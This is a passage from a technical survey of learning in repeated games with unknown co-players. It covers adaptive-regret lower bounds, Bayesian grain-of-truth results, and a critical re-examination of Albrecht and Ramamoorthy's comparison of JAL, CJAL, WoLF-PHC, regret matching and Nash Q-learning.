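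The focal agent must make its first move before it has seen anything, and the wrong move limits it to an average of 1 from then on. Its best strategy across both cases is to toss a coin and stick with the result. This earns 3/2 in expectation against either type, so its adaptive regret is 1/2. As with Grim in the prisoner's dilemma, the move that reveals the co-player's type is also the one that limits the agent's later payoffs.

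Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such grim triggers may seem unrealistic between cooperating agents, but add that an agent could reasonably retreat to a safe action when its partner doesn't behave as expected. For their main result, they still exclude unforgiving co-players and ask whether forgiveness is enough.

### Flexible and open-ended co-players

They define two degrees of forgiveness, both relative to a list of fixed strategies that the focal agent might follow. A co-player is flexible if every strategy e on the list has a value μ(e) that the agent can estimate in a trial of predictable length. After any history, if the agent follows e for s rounds, the expected gap between its average payoff in those rounds and μ(e) is at most

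c / s^r,

where c and r are constants and r is greater than 1/4. With c = 1 and r = 1/2, for example, a trial of 100 rounds has an expected error of at most 0.1. The constants are the same after every history, so a trial never has to be longer because of what happened before it.

An open-ended co-player sets no such deadline, because whatever has happened so far, the agent's long-run average is μ(e) if it follows e forever from then on. Every flexible co-player is open-ended. The two grim triggers are neither flexible nor open-ended.

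Fictitious play falls between the two definitions. Suppose both agents receive the payoffs in the table, the co-player uses fictitious play, and the focal agent has played A for 1,000 rounds. If the focal agent then tries B, the co-player keeps playing A until the count of Bs catches up. A trial of 500 rounds therefore averages 0, although B would eventually earn 2 per round. After 10,000 rounds of A, even a trial of 5,000 rounds averages 0. For any c and r, a long enough run of A makes a trial's error exceed the limit, so fictitious play is not flexible.

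It is open-ended, though, at least for fixed actions in games where both agents receive the same payoffs. If the focal agent keeps playing B, the share of Bs in its record approaches 1 and the co-player eventually switches to its best response to B. Loftin and Oliehoek also bound how long this takes. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the best response to B yields a payoff at least ε higher than any inferior response, then after a history of h rounds the co-player switches within at most about h/ε more rounds of B. It doesn't switch back while B continues.

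### The theorem

The proof uses a coordination game in which each agent has N actions. The focal agent earns 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise, and the list of alternatives consists of the N fixed actions. Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem covers every N of at least 3, every learning algorithm and every δ between 0 and (N − 2)/N. For each combination there is an open-ended co-player against which the algorithm's adaptive regret is at least

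½ · [(N − 2)/N − δ]².

Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the bound is about 0.06 with three actions, 0.32 with ten and 0.48 with a hundred, and it approaches 1/2 as N grows. In this statement the co-player is chosen after the algorithm, so the co-player's designer knows the algorithm in full.

The first case in the proof is an algorithm that always settles on one action eventually. Against a co-player that picks its actions uniformly at random, such an algorithm will have settled by some round τ with probability at least 1 − δ. At least one of the N actions, e, is its final choice with probability at most 1/N. The proof then uses a second co-player, which plays at random up to round τ. After that, it plays e whenever the algorithm has just played e, and otherwise continues at random.

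Up to round τ, the focal agent observes only random play, so it will probably settle on some other action and match by luck in one round out of N. Always playing e would have earned 1 per round in the long run. The regret is at least (N − 2)/N − δ. With ten actions, the agent averages at most about 0.2 per round when it could have earned 1.

An algorithm that never stops exploring would eventually discover e, so the proof needs a different co-player for it. This co-player also plays at random, but starts a new waiting period each time the focal agent changes its action. The designer knows the algorithm and can work out how long the agent is likely to keep its current action. The co-player waits slightly longer than that before it begins to match, and by then the agent has nearly always changed its action.

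The agent might outlast the waiting period. To keep this unlikely over infinitely many changes of action, the designer halves the permitted probability after each change, so the total probability stays below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent therefore faces only random play and averages 1/N. Any action would have earned an average of 1 if the agent had stuck with it, so the regret is at least (N − 1)/N − δ.

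An algorithm can mix the two approaches, for instance by tossing a coin at the start to decide whether it will ever settle. Let γ be the probability that it never settles when the co-player plays at random. The first kind of co-player causes a regret of at least (N − 2)/N − γ − δ, and the second at least γ · [(N − 1)/N − δ]. With ten actions and a negligible δ, these bounds are 0.8 − γ and 0.9γ. The larger of the two is smallest when γ is about 0.42, which still leaves a regret of about 0.38. Loftin and Oliehoek round such values down to get the simpler formula in the theorem.

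The result also holds under a second measure of regret, in which Loftin and Oliehoek compare the agent with what a fixed strategy could still earn after the worst possible opening. Powers and Shoham had earlier suggested a similar measure. Against the co-players in the proof, no opening reduces what a fixed strategy can earn afterwards, so this regret is exactly as large as the first.

The full theorem needs co-players that no computer can run. A computable co-player can simulate an algorithm that always explores and calculate how long to wait, but if the algorithm may or may not settle, the simulation might run forever. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could avoid adaptive regret against every computable open-ended co-player.

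The co-players in the proof also have no reason to behave as they do. If they share the focal agent's payoff, they lose as much as it does. The difficulty in the theorem comes from having to prepare for every open-ended co-player at once, not from fictitious play alone. In the coordination game, an agent that knows its co-player uses fictitious play can choose any action and repeat it until the co-player coordinates.

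Loftin and Oliehoek suggest requiring co-players to adapt for a reason. Under one version of this requirement, a co-player uses the simplest strategy that is a best response to its beliefs. A co-player certain that the focal agent would always play A would not use the first grim trigger, because always playing A is simpler and earns the same. If the co-player thought A and B equally likely, adapting would be worth the added complexity. Another version limits how many levels deep the co-player reasons about the focal agent's reasoning. They leave the design of algorithms for such co-players to later work.

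### The older difficulty with priors

Economists had met a related obstacle in studying Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy the co-player might be using. It updates these probabilities after every round and plays the best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all agents do this, play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof assumes, roughly, that each agent's prior gives the strategies the others really use a positive probability, called the "grain of truth".

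The condition is hard to meet because the co-player's real strategy is a best response to its own prior about the focal agent. The focal agent's prior must therefore cover strategies that depend on the co-player's prior. The co-player's prior must in turn cover strategies that depend on the focal agent's prior.

Small sets of strategies can satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone else defects, and then defect forever. An agent that expects the other to defect first in round 50 may do best to defect from round 49, which is another strategy of the same kind, so the beliefs are consistent. But the set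 doesn't include even tit-for-tat.

Richer sets run into a contradiction. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considered agents that optimise and whose beliefs satisfy a diversity condition. In many repeated games, each of them chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not play. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised this into a conflict between three properties:

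- Learnability: the agents learn to forecast play whenever each uses a strategy that the other considered possible.
- Diversity: the sets of strategies they consider possible are rich enough, so that they include simple variants such as the same strategy with the actions relabelled.
- Consistency: each agent considers possible at least some of the other's best responses.

Matching pennies shows how the conflict arises. Two agents each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and otherwise the mismatcher wins. Let s be a deterministic strategy for the matcher that the mismatcher considers possible. If the sets are diverse, the matcher considers it possible that its opponent is playing the "evil twin" of s, which always does the opposite of what s prescribes. By learnability, a matcher facing the twin would learn to forecast it, and an optimising matcher would then start to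 win. But s loses to its twin in every round, so s can't be a best response to the matcher's beliefs. The same argument rules out every other deterministic strategy that the mismatcher considers possible.

In a mixed group, a Bayesian agent's broad prior over learning rules may therefore not cover another Bayesian agent whose prior is equally broad.

One reply to Nachbar's result is Norman's (2022) *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, which argues that the agents need to learn to predict only optimal play, not everything they consider possible. Under this weaker requirement, consistent beliefs exist in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. This doesn't conflict with Loftin and Oliehoek's proof, which also uses a coordination game, because Norman's agents optimise, whereas the co-players in the proof do whatever the focal agent's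 algorithm handles worst.

The other reply is to construct a large set of strategies that does contain its own best responses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) was the first paper to do this, and Wyeth and colleagues completed the argument for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. The set contains every computable strategy, as well as strategies that consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the likely output of any program, including programs that consult the oracle. Such a program could query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in such cases.

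Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this set because of this randomness. His diversity condition includes a requirement that links every randomising strategy to a deterministic one in the set, and some strategies that use the oracle violate it. However, a computer can only approximate the oracle, and there is never a way to tell how close the approximation is. All the agents must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real agents, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. For agents from separate designers, a shared oracle would be the kind of prior agreement that ad hoc teamwork excludes.

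### Guarantees for restricted co-players

The problem can be solved if the co-player is flexible. De Farias and Megiddo's strategic experts algorithm (2003) tries each strategy on its list for increasingly long periods and compares the results. The periods eventually become long enough to give accurate estimates, and adaptive regret vanishes. Poland and Hutter's method allows the required trial length to grow with the number of rounds already played, n, but only more slowly than n^(1/4). After a million rounds, n^(1/4) is only about 32, whereas fictitious play may need a trial of a million rounds or more. These methods explore forever, so the second co-player in Loftin and Oliehoek's proof defeats them.

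Similar guarantees hold if the co-player responds only to the focal agent's last k actions. A short memory is not enough, however, if the co-player also responds to its own actions. Liu and colleagues show this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays the focal agent 3, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 4. The co-player has two extra actions, M1 and M2, which pay the focal agent nothing. It behaves as follows:

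1. In round 1, it plays M1 or M2.
2. In round 2, it copies the focal agent's first action if it played M1, and does the opposite if it played M2.
3. From round 3 on, it repeats its own previous action.

The co-player needs to remember only one round, but the first round determines the rest of the game because the co-player's own actions carry that information forward. Like a grim trigger, it never returns to cooperation once it starts defecting. A designer who knows the focal agent's algorithm chooses M2 if the agent is at least as likely to cooperate as to defect in round 1, and M1 otherwise. The co-player then defects forever with probability at least one half, so the focal agent can average at most 2.5. A fixed strategy would have earned at least 3, by always cooperating against M1 or always defecting against M2.

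Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of older rounds fades. If two histories have the same last L rounds, the co-player's probability of any action after one, divided by its probability after the other, must lie between 1 − γ^(L+1) and its inverse, where γ is less than 1. For one of their algorithms, γ can be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. When L = 0, the histories need not share any rounds, so the assumption limits how strongly the co-player can react to anything. With γ = 1/8, a co-player that has two actions and cooperates half the time after one history can cooperate at most about 56% of the time after any other. Tit-for-tat is far outside this limit because it moves between 0% and 100%.

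Another of their algorithms allows stronger reactions. The co-player may respond to the last M rounds in any way, as long as it keeps a minimum probability for every action, as tit-for-tat with occasional random errors does. The co-player's rule may also change over time, but the total change must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. For a given amount of change, halving the average regret takes about sixteen times as many rounds. The algorithm also uses the co-player's whole strategy after each round, including what it would have done after histories that never occurred, whereas an agent that meets a stranger sees only the actions.

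*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends policy regret to games with several states. It first considers an opponent that gives the most damaging reply to the learner's current policy and ignores past policies, so the learner's earlier experiments can't affect it. Against this opponent, keeping policy regret low amounts to learning a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and a known algorithm does this with a total regret of order √T over T episodes.

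### Learning from a population's past games

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, restrict the co-players in another way. They assume that the focal agent will join an existing population whose members already cooperate with one another. Each agent's payoffs are private and depend on its type. A population is socially intelligent if it satisfies two conditions, each with high probability:

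- Its members are consistent: whatever the partner does, a member's average external regret is small.
- They are compatible: when two members meet, both do nearly as well as in some Nash equilibrium of the one-round game that no other such equilibrium beats for both agents.

Members of one such population begin with a handshake, a sequence of actions in the first k rounds that signals each member's type. The pair then plays the equilibrium that the population has agreed on for those two types. If the partner gets the handshake wrong or later departs from the agreement, a member switches to a standard no-regret algorithm.

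Neither condition is sufficient alone. Members that are consistent but not compatible may all settle on poor outcomes, so a newcomer may be unable to learn how to do better even from unlimited recordings of their games. Members that are compatible but not consistent may punish a failed handshake forever, so a newcomer must learn the handshake almost perfectly. The number of different opening sequences it needs in the recordings then grows at least in proportion to N^(2k), where N is the number of actions and k is the number of rounds in the handshake. With two actions, N^(2k) is 1,024 for a five-round handshake and more than a million for a ten-round one.

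Meeting both conditions still doesn't help a newcomer that has no recordings. In Loftin and colleagues' example, with two actions and a handshake of five rounds, the newcomer fails the handshake with probability 31/32. The partner then protects itself without revealing its type, and the newcomer may never learn the partner's goal.

With recordings, the newcomer can use a strategy called imitate-then-commit. For the first m rounds, it copies what members did in the same situation. It then looks at the joint play so far and commits to a mixed strategy for the rest of the game. It draws this strategy at random from a set constructed so that, on average, the partner's best response earns the partner at least as much as the play so far. Because the partner is consistent, it will earn nearly as much as that best response would, or more. The newcomer only has to imitate for m rounds instead of the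 whole game.

The main cost is the number of recordings, K. With |Θ| possible types, the error from imperfect imitation is at most

N^(2(m+1)) · |Θ| · m² · log K / K.

With two actions, two types and five rounds of imitation, K must be about 36 million to bring this below 0.1. Imitating all of a 100-round game would raise the first factor from 4,096 to more than 10^60. These figures come from an upper bound, so a better method might need fewer recordings. The bound assumes the recordings show both agents' types and that members reach good outcomes within m rounds.

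Loftin and colleagues measure success by comparing the partner's payoff with the partner's worst payoff in the equilibria that the compatibility condition allows. They expect that a good result for the partner will usually be good for the newcomer too. The prisoner's dilemma is an exception, because a newcomer that always cooperates with a defector gives its partner the highest payoff in the table and earns nothing itself. A benchmark that measures the focal agent's own reward could therefore rank algorithms quite differently.

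### What a benchmark can measure

In the coordination game with a hundred actions, every algorithm has an adaptive regret of about 0.48 or more against some forgiving co-player. The worst case over all open-ended co-players therefore does little to separate good algorithms from bad ones. A benchmark has to assume a narrower class of co-players to rank algorithms, and its scores are relative to that class.

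Scores also depend on how common each co-player is. If 90% of the pool is the first grim trigger and 10% is the second, always playing A averages 1.9 and always playing B averages 1.1. If 90% is the second, the two averages are reversed.

Results also depend on whether the designer of the co-players knew the algorithms in advance. A co-player built to defeat one algorithm may be easy for another. For example, the co-player that defeats a settling algorithm plays at random until round τ and then rewards one action. A rival that tries every action a few times after round τ will find that action. A pool of co-players built against one entrant therefore puts that entrant at a disadvantage. Conversely, an entrant has an advantage if its designer knows the pool in advance, since the designer can prepare it for only those co-players.

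The length of the test restricts the class as well. For example, two agents might play a game in which both earn 2 if they match on A, 1 if they match on B, and nothing otherwise. The co-player uses fictitious play, and the pair has matched on B for 1,000 rounds. If the focal agent switches to A, it earns nothing for about 500 rounds and 2 per round after that. It takes about 1,000 rounds from the switch to catch up with an agent that stayed with B. With the same algorithms and co-player, the agent that stayed therefore scores higher in a shorter test, and the agent that switched scores higher in a longer one.

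## A comparison of five learning algorithms in mixed teams

One way to narrow the class of co-players is to have a few well-known learning algorithms play one another. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy did this in their 2012 comparison of JAL, CJAL, WoLF-PHC, regret matching and Nash Q-learning. Every agent kept learning throughout every game, and no agent had information about which algorithms the others used.

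An earlier paper, *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?* (Sullivan, Panait and colleagues, 2005), paired four algorithms in games where both agents receive the same reward. Previous research had suggested that a learner called FMQ, which favours actions that have often produced their best reward, could lead a plain reinforcement learner to the best joint action. The experiments confirmed this in three of the four games. In the fourth, where every reward was noisy, the pair found the best joint action in only about 3 of 1,000 runs, compared with 464 for two plain learners and about 142 for two FMQ learners. Sullivan and colleagues recommended giving all agents the same algorithm where the designer has the choice.

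### The games and the groups

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used games in which each player ranks the possible outcomes and the ranks serve as payoffs. With two players and two actions each, payoffs run from 1 for the worst outcome to 4 for the best. There are 24 × 24 = 576 ways to fill in the payoff table, but only 78 are structurally distinct, because many are the same game with the rows, columns or players swapped. In 21 of these, called no-conflict games, both players like the same outcome best. The other 57 are conflict games, in which the players have to compromise. The 2024 textbook by Albrecht and colleagues still includes both sets among its test environments.

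Each pair of algorithms played each of these games 50 times, for 100,000 rounds each time. The pairs included each algorithm with a copy of itself. The agents swapped roles between plays, because some games favour the row player or the column player.

For three-player games, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy adapted the procedure that Stone and colleagues had proposed for ad hoc teams. They generated 500 random games with two actions per player and payoffs from 1 to 8. For each game, they drew two co-players at random and had each of the five algorithms play with that same pair. Three random rankings have the same best outcome only 1 time in 64, so 98% of the games were conflict games.

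### Eight measures

All eight measures cover only the final fifth of a play, which is 20,000 rounds in the two-player games. Four of them describe how the agents behaved and what they earned:

- Convergence: the agent's probability of choosing each action stays within 5 percentage points of its value at the start of the final fifth.
- Final payoff: the agent's average payoff per round.
- Welfare: the sum of all the agents' final payoffs.
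- Fairness: the product of those payoffs. For a given sum, the product is highest when the payoffs are equal. For example, 3 × 3 is 9, but 4 × 2 is 8.

The other four are the percentages of plays that pass a test. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy average each agent's strategy over the final fifth and work out what the agents would expect to earn with these averaged strategies. The tests are:

- Equilibrium: no agent could raise its expected payoff by more than 5% by changing its own strategy alone.
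- Pareto optimality: the expected payoffs lie within 0.1 of the Pareto front, the set of Pareto-optimal payoff combinations.
- Welfare optimality: the highest possible welfare is at most 5% above what the strategies achieve.
- Fairness optimality: the same, for fairness.

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the 57 conflict games. With ranks as payoffs, it looks like this:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
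| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual defection passes the equilibrium test because an agent that switched to cooperation would lower its payoff from 2 to 1. It fails the other three tests because both agents would earn more if both cooperated, which would also raise welfare from 4 to 6 and fairness from 4 to 9. Mutual cooperation passes those three tests but fails the equilibrium test, since either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting.

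The tolerances allow agents to explore occasionally and still pass the tests. Suppose both agents cooperate with the same probability x. Each agent's expected payoff is then 2 + x, and would be 2 + 2x if that agent alone switched to always defecting. The pair passes the equilibrium test when x is below about 10%, the welfare test when x is at least about 86%, and the Pareto and fairness tests when x is at least about 93%. Between about 10% and 86%, it passes none of these tests.

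Averaging each agent's strategy separately can hide coordination. In *Learning Pareto-optimal Solutions in 2x2 Conflict Games*, Airiau and Sen (2006) discuss a version of Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to go out together but prefer different places. If they go to the same place, one gets 4 and the other 3; otherwise, neither gets more than 2. If they take turns choosing the place, they average 3.5 each. But each agent's averaged strategy then plays each action half the time, and two agents that did this independently would average only 2.5 each. Taking turns would fail all four tests, although its recorded welfare of 7 is the highest the game allows. This matters for JAL and CJAL because, apart from exploration, they always play the action they value most, so they can mix actions only by switching between them over time.

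### Results

All five algorithms did well in the no-conflict games. Each averaged at least 3.91 out of 4, reached an equilibrium in more than 99% of plays and passed the Pareto test in about 95% or more. JAL and CJAL did slightly better than WoLF-PHC and regret matching. Nash Q-learning did about as well as JAL and CJAL, but for a different reason. It kept playing its part of an equilibrium, and the co-player learned to play the other part.

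The next table shows the results for the 57 conflict games. The co-player's payoff is the welfare minus the agent's own payoff.

| | Converged | Own payoff | Co-player's payoff | Equilibrium | Pareto | Welfare-optimal | Fairness-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAL | 89.0% | 3.01 | 3.05 | 89.8% | 77.8% | 70.2% | 61.6% |
| CJAL | 94.6% | 3.03 | 3.07 | 84.7% | 80.5% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| WoLF-PHC | 94.3% | 3.04 | 3.02 | 90.5% | 76.4% | 69.9% | 61.4% |
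| Regret matching | 86.7% | 3.03 | 3.01 | 89.5% | 76.6% | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| Nash Q-learning | 99.9% | 3.04 | 3.02 | 87.2% | 77.7% | 69.5% | 61.0% |

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found no statistically significant differences in payoff, welfare or fairness. The differences in the test rates were also small, but some were significant. CJAL had the highest Pareto, welfare-optimal and fairness-optimal rates and the lowest equilibrium rate.

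Nash Q-learning almost always converged, but it had the second-lowest equilibrium rate. A play passes the equilibrium test only if every agent is close to a best response, so the result also depends on the co-player. Nine of the conflict games have only a mixed equilibrium. In these games, when one agent plays its equilibrium strategy, all of the other agent's strategies earn the same expected payoff, so the other agent has no incentive to learn its own equilibrium strategy. This may explain some of the failures.

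The pattern was similar in the three-player games, where payoffs go up to 8. The third column gives the average for each of the two co-players.

| | Converged | Own payoff | Each co-player's payoff | Equilibrium | Pareto | Welfare-optimal | Fairness-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAL | 85.4% | 5.80 | 5.71 | 80.4% | 71.2% | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| CJAL | 92.2% | 5.79 | 5.78 | 76.0% | 74.2% | 48.6% | 41.8% |
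| WoLF-PHC | 91.8% | 5.74 | 5.73 | 82.4% | 67.6% | 44.2% | 38.8% |
| Regret matching | 85.2% | 5.73 | 5.75 | 84.4% | 70.8% | 43.8% | 39.2% |
| Nash Q-learning | 98.0% | 5.76 | 5.74 | 79.0% | 73.4% | 45.2% | 38.8% |

The focal agent's payoff again did not differ significantly between algorithms, but groups with CJAL in the focal seat had significantly higher welfare and fairness. Most of the welfare gain went to the co-players, who earned 5.78 each with CJAL and 5.71 to 5.75 with the other algorithms. CJAL earned slightly less than JAL, so a designer who cares only about the focal agent's payoff would have no reason to prefer CJAL.

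For the overall results, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy took the plain average of the three parts, after dividing each payoff by the highest possible one.

| | Payoff | Equilibrium | Pareto | Welfare-optimal | Fairness-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAL | 82.49% | 90.07% | 82.74% | 72.00% | 66.81% |
| CJAL | 82.57% | 86.90% | 84.56% | 73.14% | 67.76% |
| WoLF-PHC | 82.12% | 90.96% | 80.12% | 70.17% | 65.53% |
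| Regret matching | 81.72% | 91.14% | 80.66% | 69.46% | 64.95% |
| Nash Q-learning | 82.56% | 88.59% | 83.49% | 71.35% | 66.39% |

The plain average gives the 21 easy games as much weight as the 57 conflict games. It also puts regret matching first on equilibrium rate, but only because of the three-player games. WoLF-PHC had a higher rate than regret matching in both sets of two-player games, and regret matching's overall lead over it is not significant.

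### Why CJAL cooperates when JAL does not

Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, the co-player has cooperated in 80% of the rounds in which the agent cooperated and in 20% of those in which it defected. CJAL, which keeps the two frequencies apart, values the actions as follows:

- Cooperate: 0.8 · 3 + 0.2 · 1 = 2.6
- Defect: 0.2 · 4 + 0.8 · 2 = 2.4

It therefore assigns a higher value to cooperation. JAL uses a single frequency q, so it values cooperation at 1 + 2q and defection at 2 + 2q, which means defection always has the higher value.

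Banerjee and Sen (2005), in *Reaching Pareto Optimality in Prisoner's Dilemma Using Conditional Joint Action Learning*, show how such a correlation arises when two copies of CJAL meet. In their main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

1. Both agents act at random for 400 rounds. Each sees the other cooperate about half the time whatever it does itself, so it values cooperation at 1.5 and defection at 3.
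2. Both start defecting. Their defections now meet only defection, so the value of defecting falls towards 1. The value of cooperating stays at 1.5 because neither agent tries it.
3. After about 600 rounds of this, defecting is worth less than 1.5 and both agents switch to cooperation.
4. Cooperation now meets cooperation. Its value rises towards 3, and the agents keep cooperating.

The agents' actions are correlated because both learn by the same rule from much the same history, and so change course together.

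Banerjee and Sen prove that this works under two conditions. The average of a cooperator's two payoffs (1.5 here) must exceed the payoff for mutual defection, and the agents must stop exploring after the random phase. When Banerjee and Sen raised the payoff for mutual defection to 2, the agents kept defecting. The agents also ended up defecting under the original payoffs when they continued to explore 10% of the time.

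Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's version of the game meets neither condition. The average of 3 and 1 is 2, which equals the payoff for mutual defection, and their agents kept choosing a random action 5% of the time. CJAL may still cooperate in some plays of this version, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

CJAL also has few partners to cooperate with in this game. JAL tends to defect, and Nash Q-learning plays the only equilibrium, mutual defection. Regret matching also tends toward defection because, as Loftin and colleagues note, mutual defection is the only outcome in which neither player has positive regret. This helps explain why regret matching had a high equilibrium rate but a low Pareto rate.

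### Is there really no clear winner?

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy conclude that no algorithm is generally better than the others and that the choice depends on which kind of solution suits the problem. In *Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems with Applications to Human-Machine Interaction*, Albrecht (2013) repeats that each algorithm was better on some criteria and worse on others.

The conclusion holds if the algorithms are judged by the focal agent's own payoff, since the overall figures differ by less than one percentage point. The case for it is weaker if they are judged by the good of the group. CJAL had the highest welfare-optimal and fairness-optimal rates in both the conflict games and the three-player games, and its own payoff was about as high as any. Its clear weakness is its equilibrium rate, which matters little if, as Shoham and colleagues argue, equilibrium is not a goal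 in itself.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy reply that an equilibrium is desirable when co-players might try to deceive the agent, because it guarantees a minimum average payoff. But an equilibrium strategy guarantees this only in some games, such as two-player zero-sum games. In others, a co-player that abandons the equilibrium can push the agent's payoff below its security level. The equilibrium rate also measures only how often play among these five algorithms ended in an equilibrium, not how well the agent would do against a deceptive algorithm.

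CJAL's advantage may come entirely from games against itself. In the two-player games, one of each algorithm's five partners is a copy of itself, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy report only averages over all partners. In the conflict games, CJAL's Pareto rate is 2.7 points above JAL's. If all five partners count equally, a lead of about 13 points in self-play would produce this gap even if the two algorithms had the same rate in mixed pairs.

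Sullivan and colleagues' results for each pair of algorithms show how much including self-play can change an average. In their noisiest game, a lenient learner, which at first overlooks low rewards, has the best average over all four partners, including itself, with 293 successful runs per 1,000. An evolutionary algorithm comes second with 193. Without self-play, the lenient learner's average drops to 81, while the evolutionary algorithm still averages 191.

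A later self-play test offers some evidence against this explanation of CJAL's lead. *SA-IGA* (2018) reports an average welfare of 6.50 for pairs of CJAL agents and 6.54 for pairs of WoLF agents over 100 random games with ranks as payoffs, so CJAL had no advantage in self-play. However, that test used the parameter settings from each algorithm's original paper, and CJAL may have performed differently in self-play under Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's settings.

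More recent simulations in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) give the payoffs for each pair, showing differences that a single average would mostly hide. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, an agent using multiplicative weights averages 0.50 against random bids, 0.41 against a no-swap-regret learner and 0.02 against a copy of itself.

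Another problem is that the payoffs are ranks. Airiau, Saha and Sen (2007), in *Evolutionary Tournament-Based Comparison of Learning and Non-Learning Algorithms for Iterated Games*, used the same 57 conflict games and stated that they treat ranks as quantities. A ranking shows that an agent prefers one outcome to another but not by how much, and the strength of that preference can affect how a learning algorithm behaves. Banerjee and Sen's two prisoner's dilemmas, with a payoff of 1 or 2 for mutual defection, rank the outcomes identically, yet CJAL agents cooperate in one and defect in the other. Testing CJAL on one set of payoffs therefore can't show how it behaves in every game with the same ranking.

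The 5% tolerances also depend on where the scale starts. If the ranks ran from 0 to 3 instead of 1 to 4, two agents in the prisoner's dilemma could each cooperate at most about 5% of the time, instead of 10%, and still pass the equilibrium test. The starting point affects the overall payoff percentages too. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe 0% as always getting the worst outcome, but they divide by the maximum, so that outcome scores 25% with two players and 12.5% with three. If it scored 0%, Nash Q-learning would move just ahead of CJAL, with both at about 78.5%.

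Albrecht and Ramamoorthy did not optimise the parameters. They acknowledge that their settings are probably not the best, but argue that this affects only how fast the algorithms learn, not what they can eventually achieve. Banerjee and Sen's results contradict this for CJAL, since the exploration rate can determine whether two copies of the algorithm end up cooperating or defecting. The settings can also affect the convergence rate. For example, WoLF-PHC changed its strategy in ever smaller steps as the game went on, which made it easier to stay within 5 percentage points at the end.

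Measuring only the final fifth of each play also does not penalize slow learning. An agent that earned little for the first 80,000 rounds would score as well as one that reached the same payoff within a hundred. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy chose this measure to compare the algorithms' eventual performance, but an agent paired with an unfamiliar one may not have 80,000 rounds in which to learn.

The choice of algorithm can still matter in the conflict games, even though the five learners earned equal payoffs there. Those five were all reasonably capable and had a long time to adapt. When Airiau and colleagues included agents that don't learn, fictitious play averaged 3.01 over all opponents, an agent that always played an equilibrium strategy averaged 2.91, and an agent that acted at random averaged 2.39.

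Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compare their findings to the "no free lunch" theorems of Wolpert and Macready, who showed, roughly, that any two algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy see a similar trade-off in their results, where CJAL has the highest Pareto rate and the lowest equilibrium rate, while regret matching has the lowest Pareto rate and the highest equilibrium rate.

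The second half of that comparison is a mistake, because WoLF-PHC's Pareto rate of 80.12% is lower than regret matching's 80.66%. Regret matching is therefore slightly ahead of WoLF-PHC on both the equilibrium rate and the Pareto rate.

The theorems also concern trade-offs between problems under a single measure of performance, whereas Albrecht and Ramamoorthy look at trade-offs between measures on the same games. The theorems don't imply that an algorithm with a high Pareto rate must have a low equilibrium rate, and in the no-conflict games JAL scored above 99% on both.

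Whether the two goals conflict depends on the game. According to Airiau and colleagues, 42 of the 57 conflict games have exactly one equilibrium, which is in pure strategies. That equilibrium is Pareto-optimal in all but 4 of the 42 games. One of the 4 is the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent has to give up one goal to reach the other.

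## Two large tournaments of learning algorithms

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's five algorithms earned almost the same payoffs. Two larger tournaments, one with 11 algorithms and one with 25, showed clear differences, but their rankings conflict. Plain Q-learning won the smaller tournament and finished 15th in the larger one.

### Winning without beating anyone

Both tournaments were round robins, in which every entrant plays every other entrant, and usually a copy of itself, and the highest total score wins. The best-known round robins are Robert Axelrod's tournaments in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat won those on total score without outscoring any opponent in their match, as Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*.

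Tit-for-tat defects only after its co-player has defected, so it can never have more lone defections than its co-player. It makes up for this by scoring well with other cooperative entrants. The table shows a toy tournament of ten-round games. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other agent gets 0. Each row shows one entrant's score against each co-player, including a copy of itself.

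| | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Always defect | Grim | Total without Grim | Total with Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 | 30 | 69 | 99 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 | 14 | 74 | 88 |
| Grim | 30 | 30 | 9 | 30 | – | 99 |

An entrant's score in a round-robin tournament depends on who else has entered. Without Grim, the entrant that always defects wins because it scores 50 points against the entrant that always cooperates. When Grim joins, the entrant that always defects comes last, even though it still outscores every other entrant when they play each other.

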